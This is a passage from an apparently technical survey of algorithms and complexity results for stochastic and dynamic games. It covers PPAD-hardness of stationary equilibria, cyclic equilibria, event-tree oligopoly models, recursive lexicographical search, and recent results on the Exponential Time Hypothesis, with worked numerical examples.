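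The test works because raising an ending's value by some amount raises every other value by no more than that. With discounting, the value that K's edges produce therefore rises more slowly than the value given to K, so the two agree at exactly one point. Once the comparison is settled, Max moves to J, Min moves to K, and solving X = 1/4 + X/2 gives exactly X = 1/2, which repeatedly halving an interval would only have approximated.

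Each comparison can require a full run of the algorithm for games with one fewer random vertex. If that algorithm takes T operations, the new one takes about T² times a fixed power of the graph's size. Each random vertex therefore roughly doubles the exponent, and with k random vertices the algorithm takes N to the power O(2ᵏ) operations, where N is 2 plus the number of vertices and edges.

For long-run averages, the algorithm chooses a discount factor γ so close to 1 that the optimal strategies are the same for every larger γ. These strategies are then also optimal for the average. Even with one player and one random vertex, 1 − γ may have to be exponentially small. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick's bound for strategy iteration would then be exponential, but the number of operations this algorithm uses does not depend on γ.

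The following comparison covers algorithms for games with few random vertices. The number of vertices is n, R bounds the payoffs, and D is a common denominator of the probabilities.

| Algorithm | Games | Bound for k random vertices |
|---|---|---|
| Gimbert and Horn | Reaching a target | k! times a polynomial |
| Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen | Reaching a target, fair coins only | Order k2ᵏ(k log k + n) |
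| Auger, Coucheney and Strozecki | Reaching a target | 2 to the power O(k), times a polynomial, on average |
| Boros and colleagues | Long-run average, whole-number payoffs | (nDk) to the power O(k), times R and a power of log R |
| Lu and colleagues | Long-run average, any real payoffs | N to the power O(2ᵏ) |

With k = 10 random vertices, 2ᵏ is 1,024, so the exponent in Lu and colleagues' bound is far larger than the one in Boros and colleagues' bound. Lu and colleagues' bound is smaller only when k is very small and the payoffs or denominators are enormous.

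## Equilibria when interests differ and states repeat, 2005 to 2026

The polynomial algorithm for turn-based zero-sum games works because every vertex has a single value. When the players' interests differ, a vertex can have many equilibrium payoffs, and the strategies at different vertices must be consistent with one another. This can be hard because players may move at the same time and because play may return to a state it has left.

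### One table of payoffs

Simultaneous moves alone are enough to make equilibria hard to compute. Articles published in 2009 by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou and by Chen, Deng and Teng proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a single table of payoffs is PPAD-complete, even with two players.

The hard part of computing an equilibrium in a two-player game is finding which actions the players use. Once those are known, a linear program can find the probabilities, because each player's probabilities only have to make the other player's chosen actions equally good and no other action better. But with 20 actions each, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations of used actions. With three or more players, the conditions also contain products of probabilities, so the solution can be irrational. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding an exact equilibrium in such games is complete for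 FIXP, a class of fixed-point problems whose functions may multiply and divide the unknowns.

Solving a tree with one simultaneous move is therefore at least as hard as solving the table at that node. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) point out in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* that backward induction reduces a game with a fixed horizon to one table per state and stage, so solving the game is as hard as solving a single table, up to a polynomial factor.

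Turn-based games are easy on any finite tree or fixed horizon, so those with no last stage show what returning to earlier states adds.

### A game in which backward induction never settles

In 2005, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, showed that the existing versions of value iteration cannot find stationary equilibria in all general-sum games. A game of the type they used has two states, and each player moves in one of them. Keeping leaves the game where it is, and sending moves it to the other state. The discount factor is γ = ¾, and player 1's payoff comes first:

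| State | Who moves | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player earns 1 per stage by keeping, but would rather be in the other state while the other player does the right thing there. Without randomisation, the best replies go round in a circle:

- If player 2 always keeps, state 2 is worth 3/(1 − ¾) = 12 to player 1. Sending is worth ¾ · 12 = 9 and keeping forever only 4, so player 1 sends.
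- If player 1 always sends, player 2 can collect 3 at every second stage by sending the game back. This is worth 36/7, or about 5.14, which is more than the 4 from keeping, so player 2 sends.
- If player 2 always sends, player 1 earns nothing by sending, and so keeps.
- If player 1 always keeps, player 2 earns nothing by sending, and so keeps, which leads back to the first case.

A stationary equilibrium must therefore make both players indifferent between keeping and sending. In state 1, player 1 can get 4 by keeping, and sending is worth ¾ of the value of state 2. State 2 must therefore be worth 16/3 to player 1. If player 2 sends with probability q, state 2 is worth (1 − q)(3 + ¾ · 16/3) + q · ¾ · 4 = 7 − 4q to player 1, which equals 16/3 when q = 5/12. By the same reasoning, player 1 sends with probability 2/3. This is the only stationary equilibrium.

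Backward induction can't find these probabilities because it only determines which action is better. Suppose the game has a fixed number of stages. Let x be how much more player 1 expects from the remaining stages if they start in state 2 rather than state 1, and let y be how much more player 2 expects if they start in state 1 rather than state 2. Sending reduces a player's current payoff by 1, so player 1 sends if ¾x is more than 1, and player 2 sends if ¾y is more than 1.

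| Stages left | x | y | Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | Send | Keep |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Send | Send |
| 4 | −2.25 | 1.5 | Keep | Send |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | Keep | Keep |
| 6 | 1.25 | −1 | Keep | Keep |
| 7 | 2.94 | −1.75 | Send | Keep |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | Send | Send |

Whenever player 1 sends and player 2 keeps, the next x is exactly 3 and the next y is exactly 2, whatever they were before. Row 8 is therefore the same as row 3, and the five rows from 3 to 7 repeat forever. How a player should start a long game depends on the remainder when the game's length is divided by five, so value iteration does not converge.

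The repeating pattern is itself an equilibrium of the endless game. Both players count the stages and follow the five rows in order: first player 1 would send and player 2 would keep, then both would keep for two stages, then only player 2 would send, then both would send, and so on. Every choice is the best one given what follows, so the plan is subgame-perfect by the one-deviation principle. Zinkevich and colleagues call such a plan a cyclic equilibrium. Here it pays both players more than the stationary one:

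| Starting state | Stationary equilibrium | Cyclic equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5.33 | 6.10, 6.28 |
| 2 | 5.33, 4 | 9.10, 4.28 |

### From many players to two

Deng and colleagues proved in 2021 that computing an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Their proof covers discounted games with any number of players and simultaneous moves, and the required accuracy may have as many digits as the input allows. The problem was already known to be PPAD-hard for a single payoff table, so the new result was that it stays in PPAD when there are many states.

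They did this by adapting a function that John Nash had used to prove that equilibria exist. It starts from any set of stationary strategies and shifts each player, in each state, towards actions that would pay more. If an action's current probability is π(a), and always choosing it in that state would raise the player's payoff from there by g(a), with g(a) = 0 if it wouldn't, the new probability is

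(π(a) + g(a)) / (1 + sum of all the gains).

In the two-state game, suppose both players always keep. Player 1 gets 4 in state 1 and would get 9 by sending, a gain of 5, so its probability of sending rises from 0 to 5/6. Player 2 has nothing to gain, so its strategy does not change.

The function leaves a set of strategies unchanged exactly when those strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium. If some action offered a gain, the formula would lower the probability of every action in use that offers none. There is always at least one such action, because the current payoff is an average of the payoffs from the actions in use, and they can't all exceed their average. So at a fixed point, no player can gain by changing their choice in a single state, and by the one-deviation principle, no other deviation brings a gain either.

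The proof that the problem is in PPAD has to show that a computer can search for the fixed point by following a path through a fine grid of strategies. This works only if the function does not change too abruptly between neighbouring grid points. Deng and colleagues show that a small change in the strategies changes the function's value by at most 9nS²A²R/(1 − γ)² times as much, where S is the number of states, A the largest number of actions and R the largest payoff. For the fishing game this factor is 172,800. The grid is enormous, but each step along the path needs only a short calculation, as the definition of PPAD requires. The search can stop at any end of any path, whereas finding the end of one particular path is much harder (PSPACE-complete).

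This left open whether turn-based games are easier, since a turn-based game with one state is trivial. Jin and colleagues proved in 2022 that finding a stationary equilibrium of a turn-based game with many players is PPAD-hard, even if the discount factor is fixed, each player moves in only one state, and each player has non-zero payoffs in at most four states.

They also found a class of games that is easy to solve, in which each player moves in one state and receives payoffs only there, and these payoffs all have the same sign. Such games have an equilibrium without randomisation, and an algorithm can find an approximate one in polynomial time by letting players switch to better strategies in turn. Every switch raises the same quantity, so no combination of strategies can recur. The two-state game is not in this class because each player can earn 3 while the other is moving. Without those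 two payoffs, both players would keep.

### Correlation does not help

In 2022, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang showed in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that computing equilibria is hard even with two players. This hardness also applies to a weaker solution concept that is easy to compute for a single payoff table.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action, and each player decides whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation. In the earlier table where two players get (4, 1) if both choose A, (1, 4) if both choose B and nothing otherwise, the mediator can toss a coin between the two matching outcomes, which gives each player an expected payoff of 2.5. A player who ignores the mediator and always chooses their favourite action matches half the time, for an expected payoff of 2. The conditions are linear in the probabilities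 of the joint actions, so a linear program finds such an equilibrium quickly.

A stationary coarse correlated equilibrium of a stochastic game requires the mediator to use the same probabilities whenever play is in the same state. In a turn-based game, only one player chooses in each state, so the mediator has nothing to correlate and the equilibrium is a stationary Nash equilibrium. Finding one to within a fixed error ε is PPAD-hard with two players and a fixed discount factor.

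This theorem requires the strategies to be nearly optimal from every state. If they only have to be nearly optimal on average over a random starting state, the players may make large mistakes in a small fraction of the states. To show that this version is also hard, the three researchers had to assume a conjecture called "PCP for PPAD". Roughly, it states that certain systems of constraints are PPAD-hard to solve even when a solution may violate a small fraction of them.

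### Building a circuit out of turns

The earlier hardness proofs for turn-based games were long. The first needed many players, and lowering that number to five and then to two required an intricate assignment of states to players. In October 2025, Hansen and Nie gave a much shorter proof, starting from Pure-Circuit, a problem that Deligkas and co-authors had proved PPAD-complete in 2022.

The puzzle is a network of nodes joined by gates, and each node must receive the value 0, 1 or "undecided". There are three kinds of gate:

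- NOT has one input and one output. An input of 0 forces the output to be 1, and an input of 1 forces it to be 0.
- OR has two inputs. The output must be 1 if either input is 1, and 0 if both are 0.
- PURIFY has one input and two outputs. Both outputs must copy an input of 0 or 1, and if the input is undecided, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

In all other cases the outputs may have any value. The puzzle is hard because it has both PURIFY gates and loops. Calling every node undecided would solve every puzzle that had no PURIFY gates. If there were no loops, you could work out the gates one by one from the inputs, which is a form of backward induction.

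Hansen and Nie turn each node into a state in which one player chooses between actions 0 and 1, and the probability of action 1 represents the node's value. A probability of at most about 0.05 counts as 0, one of at least about 0.93 counts as 1, and anything in between counts as undecided. Choosing action 1 gives the other player a reward of 1 and the mover a reward of 0. The discount factor is ½, and the players strictly alternate turns.

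A NOT gate has an input state u, where player 2 moves, and an output state v, where player 1 moves. At v, action 0 leads to u, and action 1 leads to a side state that gives player 1 a fixed payoff, such as 0.6, after which both players receive nothing. Either payoff comes at the next stage, so the two can be compared directly. If player 2 chooses action 1 at u with probability p, going to u gives player 1 an expected payoff of p at the next stage. Player 1 may also receive later payoffs, but only at every second stage, so these are worth at most 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. Going to u is therefore worth between p and p + 1/3.

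If u stands for 0, then p is at most 0.05 and going there is worth less than 0.39, so player 1 prefers the side state and chooses action 1. If u stands for 1, going there is worth at least 0.93, and player 1 chooses action 0. In any equilibrium, v therefore has the opposite value to u.

The other gates work in the same way:

| Gate | What action 1 does | What action 0 pays |
|---|---|---|
| OR | Leads to either input, with probability ½ each | 0.42 |
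| PURIFY, first output | Leads to the input | 0.88 |
| PURIFY, second output | Leads to the input | 0.44 |

The two PURIFY outputs depend on how the same input compares with different amounts. If p is at most 0.49, going to the input is worth less than 0.83, and the first output is certainly 0. If p is at least 0.49, the second output is certainly 1. So at least one output is always certainly 0 or 1.

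The puzzle remains PPAD-complete if its nodes form two groups and every gate leads from one group to the other. Each group can then belong to a different player, so two players are enough. Any stationary equilibrium of the game gives a solution to the puzzle, so an algorithm that found such equilibria quickly would solve every problem in PPAD quickly. Because the gates tolerate small errors, the proof also covers ε-approximate equilibria for any ε below (3 − 2√2)/288, or about 0.0006, when payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

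### Exact equilibria with two, three and four players

Proving that a problem is PPAD-hard does not show that it is in PPAD. The 2021 result covers approximate equilibria, and an exact equilibrium could be harder to find. Hansen and Nie proved that exact equilibria are no harder to find than approximate ones in games where two players take turns.

The obstacle is that when player 2 randomises, player 1's payoff contains products of unknowns, namely player 2's probabilities and the values of the next states. Hansen and Nie avoid these products by searching only for the values. In a state where player 1 moves, player 1's value is the largest payoff available, and player 2's value may be any number between the lowest and the highest payoff that player 1's best actions give player 2. These rules use only addition, multiplication by constants, and comparisons, and Etessami and Yannakakis had shown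 that fixed points of such functions can be found within PPAD.

Once the values are known, a linear program finds the probabilities. In the two-state game, the values in state 1 are 4 for player 1 and 16/3 for player 2. Player 1 is indifferent there. If player 1 sends with probability p, player 2 gets 4 + 2p, which equals 16/3 only if p = 2/3.

With three players, this no longer works. Player 1's probabilities in a state determine the payoffs of both other players, so two values that look possible separately may not be possible together. The exact equilibrium probabilities can then be irrational numbers. In one of Hansen and Nie's games, three players take turns in a circle, and each can pass or stop the game. In the only stationary equilibrium, each passes with probability (1612 − 252√2)/1367, which is about 0.92.

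Three-player games that each have an equilibrium involving the square root of a chosen whole number can be combined into a harder game with a fourth player. Player 4's payoff depends on how these games end, and player 4 chooses between a random one of them and a fixed payoff. The payoffs are scaled so that the random game is better exactly when the sum of the square roots exceeds a given number t. Finding a stationary equilibrium therefore requires deciding whether the sum exceeds t, and nobody knows how to do that in polynomial time, or even in NP. The exact complexity for three or more players is still open, including whether the problem is FIXP-hard.

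### What a clock changes

In all these hardness results, players must play the same way every time they return to a state, so the values at all the nodes in a loop of gates must be consistent simultaneously. If players may also take the stage number into account, play at v at stage 10 depends on play at u at stage 11, not on a single value of u. The values then no longer have to be consistent around the loop, and backward induction can compute them from any late stage back to the first.

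In discounted games, ignoring the distant future changes payoffs only slightly. In the two-state game, a player can gain less than 0.01 after stage 25. The algorithm makes one comparison per state for each of the first 25 stages, or 50 in all. The result is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.01, whatever the players do from stage 26 onwards.

Backward induction over a limited number of stages also works for the games that Hansen and Nie build from circuits. With γ = ½ and payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the stages after the first 11 are worth at most 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, in total. This is below 0.0006, the error up to which stationary equilibria are PPAD-hard to find. For a circuit with a million nodes, backward induction would need tens of millions of comparisons to find an equilibrium with this accuracy, while no polynomial-time method is known for finding an equally accurate stationary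 one.

As with value iteration, the method takes polynomial time only if γ is fixed or does not come too close to 1. If the players move simultaneously, a clock does not remove the hardness of the tables, although it makes coarse correlated equilibria easy to find. The following table is for approximate equilibria from every starting state, with a fixed discount factor:

| Type of equilibrium | Players take turns | Players move simultaneously |
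|---|---|---|
| Nash, may depend on the stage | Polynomial | PPAD-complete |
| Nash, stationary | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Coarse correlated, may depend on the stage | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Coarse correlated, stationary | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

The last row is no harder than PPAD because every stationary Nash equilibrium is also a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium.

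How much this makes the hardness results matter depends on why one wants a stationary equilibrium. Jin and colleagues give two reasons. A stationary strategy is short to write down, and a single player in a Markov decision process never needs anything else. The first reason is weaker when γ is fixed, because a strategy that covers a few dozen stages can be enough. The second does not carry over to several players, since in the two-state game both players do better with strategies that depend on the stage than in the only stationary equilibrium. Unlike a stationary equilibrium, such strategies require the players to agree on which stage it is. Two firms that have competed for decades, for example, may have no common starting date to count from.

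Stage-dependent strategies are also easier to learn. The 2022 work on coarse correlated equilibria includes an algorithm for players who do not know the payoffs or transition probabilities and must learn them by playing. The number of plays it needs to find an approximate stage-dependent equilibrium is polynomial in the size of the game and linear in the number of players. The earlier method that produced Markov strategies needed exponentially many plays.

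### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

PPAD-completeness shows that a problem is among the hardest in its class, but not how long it takes to solve. For more precise lower bounds, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each of which can be met in any of three ways. Under this hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above 0.

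The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. OpenAI announced a disproof on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The new algorithm takes 2 to the power O(n · log log n / √log n) steps, times a polynomial, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another disproof, which an internal Claude model found on 16 October. Both companies have computer-checked proofs. Cook (2026) reported a simpler argument a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

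The improvement has no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm only tries all possibilities unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. But any lower bound that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis has lost its basis.

In 2003, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta found a quasi-polynomial algorithm that, for any fixed ε, computes an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player payoff table with N actions per player in about N^(log N) steps. It can also find one whose total payoff is close to that of the best equilibrium. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein proved in 2015 that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium with near-best total payoff much faster.

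Most of their bound still follows from a slightly weaker assumption. Their proof turns a 3-SAT problem with n variables into a table in which log N is roughly √n. An algorithm that took only N to the power (log N)⁰·⁹ steps would therefore solve 3-SAT in roughly 2 to the power n⁰·⁹⁵ steps. For large n that is far faster than the new algorithms, so it remains possible that 3-SAT cannot be solved that quickly.

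The lower bound for finding any approximate equilibrium of a table, good or bad, does not rely on 3-SAT. Rubinstein proved in 2016 that for some fixed ε this problem also takes nearly N to the power log N steps, if a hypothesis about PPAD is true. The hypothesis is that finding the end of a path among 2ⁿ rooms takes about 2ⁿ steps, up to factors of log n in the exponent. The new 3-SAT algorithms do not refute it, because they save less in the exponent than it allows for.

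The hardness results for stochastic games use neither hypothesis and assume only that no polynomial algorithm solves every problem in PPAD. They also suggest that turn-based games are harder than tables in one respect. For two players and a fixed ε, a quasi-polynomial algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium of a table, but one that found stationary equilibria of turn-based games with an error below 0.0006 would solve all of PPAD in quasi-polynomial time.

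## State graphs that only move forward or are close to trees, 1990 to 2023

Stationary equilibria are hard to compute in games where play can return to a state it has left, but in many economic games it can't. For example, technology improves and does not get worse, and a customer who has bought a games console stops looking for one. An algorithm can then work backwards over the states, which are often far fewer than the nodes of the history tree. A graph with cycles may also need only a few cuts before backward induction works on it.

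### Games on an event tree

In the 1980s, a few exporters, including the Soviet Union, the Netherlands, Norway and Algeria, supplied much of Europe's imported gas. They had to invest years ahead without knowing future demand. In 1987, Georges Zaccour modelled their competition as a game on an event tree with random demand. Haurie, Zaccour and Smeers developed the approach in *Stochastic equilibrium programming for dynamic oligopolistic markets* (1990).

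Parilina and Zaccour (2016), in *Strategic support of node-consistent cooperative outcomes in dynamic games*, set out the general model. At each node of the tree, every player chooses an action, such as how much to produce and how much to invest. The game also has a state x, such as the firms' capacities, which follows from what happened at the previous node m:

x(n) = f(x(m), u(m)),

where u(m) lists all the actions at m. All the nodes that directly follow m therefore start with the same capacities. A player's expected payoff is the sum over all nodes of π(n) · γᵗ times the payoff at n, where π(n) is the probability of reaching n and t is its period. A strategy assigns one action to each node. Researchers call such a strategy S-adapted, with S for "sample", because it adapts to the chance events that actually occur.

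Suppose that two firms will sell the same product next year, when demand will be high or low with probability ½ each. If they sell q₁ and q₂ units, the price is 80 − q₁ − q₂ when demand is high and 50 − q₁ − q₂ when it is low. A unit costs 30 to make. This year, each firm can spend k² to lower its own unit cost by k. The event tree has three nodes, so a plan for firm 1 consists of three numbers: its investment k₁, its output h₁ if demand is high, and its output l₁ if demand is low. Its expected profit is

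½ · h₁ · (50 + k₁ − h₁ − h₂) + ½ · l₁ · (20 + k₁ − l₁ − l₂) − k₁².

In an equilibrium, no small change to any of the three numbers can raise this profit, so

- 50 + k₁ − 2h₁ − h₂ = 0,
- 20 + k₁ − 2l₁ − l₂ = 0,
- ½h₁ + ½l₁ − 2k₁ = 0.

Firm 2 has the same three equations with the subscripts swapped. Solving all six together gives k = 7, h = 19 and l = 9 for both firms, and each expects a profit of 172.

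If demand could be so low that a firm would rather produce nothing, the second equation might have no sensible solution. The condition then becomes that either output is positive and the equation holds, or output is zero and producing a little would not raise profit. A set of such either-or conditions with linear expressions is a linear complementarity problem, for which standard software exists. Genc, Reynolds and Sen write a two-period game of investment in capacity this way in *Dynamic Oligopolistic Games Under Uncertainty* (2005). They give each firm a separate investment for every demand scenario and require these investments to be equal, because a firm can't know in advance which scenario will occur.

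The example can also be written as a single optimisation problem, with the function

½ · [(50 + k₁)h₁ + (50 + k₂)h₂ − h₁² − h₂² − h₁h₂] + ½ · [(20 + k₁)l₁ + (20 + k₂)l₂ − l₁² − l₂² − l₁l₂] − k₁² − k₂².

When either firm changes one of its own numbers, this function changes by exactly as much as that firm's profit, so its only maximum is the only equilibrium. Most games have no such function but may still have a unique equilibrium. Parilina and Zaccour point out that if the players choose all their actions in advance, an event-tree game becomes a game with a single move, so J. Ben Rosen's 1965 uniqueness conditions for such games apply. The 2022 textbook by Parilina, Reddy and Zaccour gives existence and uniqueness results, and extends the model to games that can end at any node.

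### What a plan for each node leaves out

The equilibrium with k = 7, in which firm 1 earns 172, is not subgame-perfect. If firm 1 invests 10 instead and firm 2 keeps to its plan of producing 19 when demand is high and 9 when it is low, firm 1 can earn at most 165.25. But firm 2 does better to produce less once firm 1's costs are lower. In the equilibrium of next year's game, firm 1 produces 21 and firm 2 produces 18 if demand is high, and 11 and 8 if it is low. Firm 1 then earns 181, so it gains by investing 10.

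Outputs must depend on the investments as well as the node to account for such reactions. By backward induction, firm 1 produces (50 + 2k₁ − k₂)/3 when demand is high and (20 + 2k₁ − k₂)/3 when it is low. Each firm now also invests to make the other produce less. Both invest 10, so neither gains an advantage. Each produces 20 when demand is high and 10 when it is low, and earns only 150.

Strategies that depend only on the node are open-loop, and those that also depend on the state are feedback strategies. Parilina and Zaccour (2025), in *Robust dynamic games played over event trees*, found only one earlier study of event-tree games that used feedback strategies, although these lead to subgame-perfect equilibria. Their model does not assume that the probabilities are known, and each player plans for the worst-case probabilities. In the example, the worst case is that low demand is certain,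 so both firms would invest about 5.7 instead of 10.

Pineau and Murto, in *An Oligopolistic Investment Model of the Finnish Electricity Market*, defend open-loop plans because electricity companies usually stick to their investment plans for some time and respond more to outside shocks than to one another. Such plans also have a weaker kind of consistency, in that they stop being an equilibrium only after a firm has departed from them. If both firms have invested 7 and recompute next year's equilibrium, they find 19 and 9 again.

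Open-loop plans also take much less computation when the state has many parts. If two firms each have three kinds of power station, the state consists of six capacities. With 20 possible values for each, backward induction with feedback strategies has to solve 64 million cases at every node. An open-loop plan needs only the one set of capacities that arises at each node. Genc and colleagues solve examples for Ontario's electricity market that they say dynamic programming clearly could not solve.

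The number of nodes is the main obstacle. Pineau and Murto let Finnish demand grow by either 0 or 3 per cent in each period, so the number of nodes doubles every period. The 1,024 nodes after ten periods have only 11 levels of demand among them, because the order of good and bad periods doesn't affect demand. But firms that saw the growth early may have invested more than firms that saw it late, so an algorithm can't simply merge nodes with the same demand.

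The last period also makes it hard to sustain cooperation. If the firms agree to maximise their joint profit, each can gain by breaking the agreement at the end, when nobody can punish it, and by backward induction the agreement then fails from the start. Parilina and Zaccour's 2016 article therefore uses the weaker subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium, in which players punish anyone who breaks the agreement and no player can gain more than ε by deviating.

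### When players move the state forward

On an event tree, only chance decides which node comes next. Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2015), in *Recursive Lexicographical Search*, study games in which the players' actions also affect the next state but can never return the game to an earlier state. In a patent race, for example, firms gain knowledge at a rate that depends on their spending, and they don't forget it. The tree of blocks in Bitcoin mining also only grows, but its size has no limit.

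The state in these games has a directional part d and may have another part, such as whose turn it is, that can change back and forth. An arrow runs from one value of d to another if play can move that way under some strategies. The game is directional if the arrows never form a cycle. Play may stay at the same value of d for any length of time.

In the main example, two firms sell the same good. The firm with the lower unit cost serves the whole market at a price equal to its rival's cost, so it earns the difference. The best available technology has a unit cost c that falls from time to time and never rises. In each period, either firm can pay to adopt this technology and produce at cost c from the next period on. A state is a list (c₁, c₂, c) of the two firms' costs and the best available cost.

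The smallest version has only the costs 2 and 0. Let adopting cost 6 and the discount factor be 0.9, and let the best available cost fall from 2 to 0 with probability ½ in each period. State recursion, which is backward induction over groups of states, solves the five states in this order:

1. In (0, 0, 0), both firms have the best technology and earn nothing, so the payoffs are (0, 0).
2. In (0, 2, 0), firm 1 earns 2 per period, or 20 in total. Firm 2 could catch up, but then neither would earn anything, so it does not invest. The payoffs are (20, 0). In (2, 0, 0), they are (0, 20).
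3. In (2, 2, 0), either firm can adopt the new technology. This state has several equilibria.
4. In (2, 2, 2), there is nothing better to adopt. The firms wait, and the state is worth 9/11 as much to each of them as (2, 2, 0).

A firm that adopts alone in (2, 2, 0) gets −6 + 0.9 · 20 = 12. The payoffs are:

| | Firm 2 adopts | Firm 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 adopts | −6, −6 | 12, 0 |
| Firm 1 waits | 0, 12 | The same state next period |

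In one equilibrium firm 1 adopts and firm 2 waits, and in another they do the reverse. In the third, each firm adopts with probability 2/3 in every period until at least one does, and both have an expected payoff of 0. The whole game therefore has three Markov perfect equilibria, one for each equilibrium at this state.

Steps 3 and 4 solve games that may stay in the same state for any number of periods, like Shapley's games with one state. The method works without a last period because it orders the calculation by state, not by time. To find the order in general, an algorithm removes every value of d that no arrow leaves and repeats this on the remaining values. Values removed in the same round can't lead to one another, so the algorithm can solve them separately.

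Iskhakov and colleagues contrast state recursion with the usual practice of updating guesses until they settle. In a 2010 study of competition between video game consoles, Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta reported that updating guesses often produced oscillations, especially when there were several equilibria. The game in the console study is directional, because the number of customers who have bought each console only rises, so state recursion can solve it in a known number of steps.

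### Counting every Markov perfect equilibrium

To find all the equilibria, an algorithm has to try every combination of choices at the separate states. These choices are not independent. Choosing a different equilibrium at a late state changes the payoffs of earlier states, and this can change how many equilibria they have. Recursive lexicographical search deals with this by writing the choices as a string of digits, one for each state, with the latest stages of the game on the left. The digit 0 stands for a state's first equilibrium, 1 for its second, and so on. The search then works like a car's mileage counter whose wheels have different numbers of digits:

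1. Set every digit to 0, run state recursion, and record how many equilibria each state has.
2. Add 1 to the rightmost digit. If that state has no further equilibrium, reset the digit to 0 and carry the 1 to the next digit on the left.
3. Solve the earlier stages of the game again, since the changed choice may affect them, and update their numbers of equilibria.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when a 1 is carried past the left end.

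Every string the search produces describes an actual equilibrium. The choices to the left of the changed digit are still valid, and every digit to its right is 0, which is always a valid choice because each state has at least one equilibrium. In the game with five states, the search visits three strings, whereas trying three digits in every position would mean checking 3⁵ = 243. The running time grows in proportion to the number of equilibria.

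Iskhakov and colleagues ran the search on a laptop for larger versions of the duopoly game:

| Cost levels | Combinations of costs | Who can invest | Markov perfect equilibria | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | Both firms in every period | 127 | 0.008 seconds |
| 4 | 30 | Both firms in every period | 46,707 | 0.334 seconds |
| 5 | 55 | Both firms in every period | 192,736,405 | 45 minutes |
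| 5 | 55 | One firm at a time | 1 | 0.006 seconds |

With five cost levels, trying three digits in every position would mean checking 3⁵⁵ strings, or about 1.7 × 10²⁶. When both firms can invest, each state has one, three or five equilibria for given choices at later states, and the algorithm finds them exactly by solving quadratic equations. The total becomes large because these numbers multiply across states.

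Taking turns removes many of the equilibria. In the small game, whichever firm gets the first chance to invest at state (2, 2, 0) takes it, because waiting could let its rival take the market. This makes the equilibrium unique. Iskhakov and colleagues also find a unique equilibrium in larger games if the firms take turns and the technology improves in every period. But if the right to invest passes between the firms at random, a game with six cost levels can have 3,138,026 equilibria.

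These counts matter for applied economics, where researchers usually compute one equilibrium, often a symmetric one, and draw conclusions from it. The vast majority of equilibria in the duopoly game are asymmetric. In many of them, the firms overtake each other repeatedly, whereas Riordan and Salant had conjectured in 1994 that one firm would generally make all the investments. Iskhakov's *Structural Estimation of Directional Dynamic Games with Multiple Equilibria* describes a later method that uses market data to estimate both the parameters of such a game and which equilibria the firms are playing.

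The search finds all the Markov perfect equilibria only if some other method can find all the equilibria at each stage. It also does not help if play can eventually move from any state to any other, as in models where firms enter a market, leave it and come back. An algorithm can treat all the states on a cycle as one stage, but it must then solve them together, which means solving the whole game at once if the cycle includes every state.

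### Guessing the value of one vertex

In turn-based zero-sum games, an algorithm can sometimes break the cycles instead. Backward induction solves Condon's simple stochastic games in linear time if the graph has no cycles. In the following game, an ending's number is the payoff to Max, and chance picks each of its two edges with probability ½:

| Vertex | Who moves | Where the token can go |
|---|---|---|
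| H | Chance | P or Q |
| P | Max | An ending worth 0.3, or R |
| Q | Min | An ending worth 0.8, or S |
| R | Chance | H, or an ending worth 0 |
| S | Chance | H, or an ending worth 1 |

The graph has two cycles, H–P–R and H–Q–S, and both pass through H. If H were an ending with a known value, no cycles would remain. So guess that H is worth 0.5. Then R is worth 0.25 and S is worth 0.75. Max takes the 0.3 at P, Min moves to S at Q, and H should be worth ½ · 0.3 + ½ · 0.75 = 0.525. This is more than the guess, so the guess was too low. Repeatedly halving the range of possible values gives:

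| Guess for H | P | Q | Value of H computed from P and Q | The guess is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.525 | Too low |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.8 | 0.5875 | Too high |
| 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0.8 | 0.5563 | Too high |
| 0.5625 | 0.3 | 0.7813 | 0.5406 | Too high |

The comparison always correctly shows whether the guess is too high or too low because the computed value rises more slowly than the guess, as in Lu and colleagues' test for random vertices. Here it rises at most half as fast, since R and S each lead to an ending half the time.

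After four guesses, the value h of H must lie between 0.5 and 0.5625. Throughout this range, Max takes the 0.3 and Min moves to S, so h = ½ · 0.3 + ½ · (½h + ½), which gives h = 8/15.

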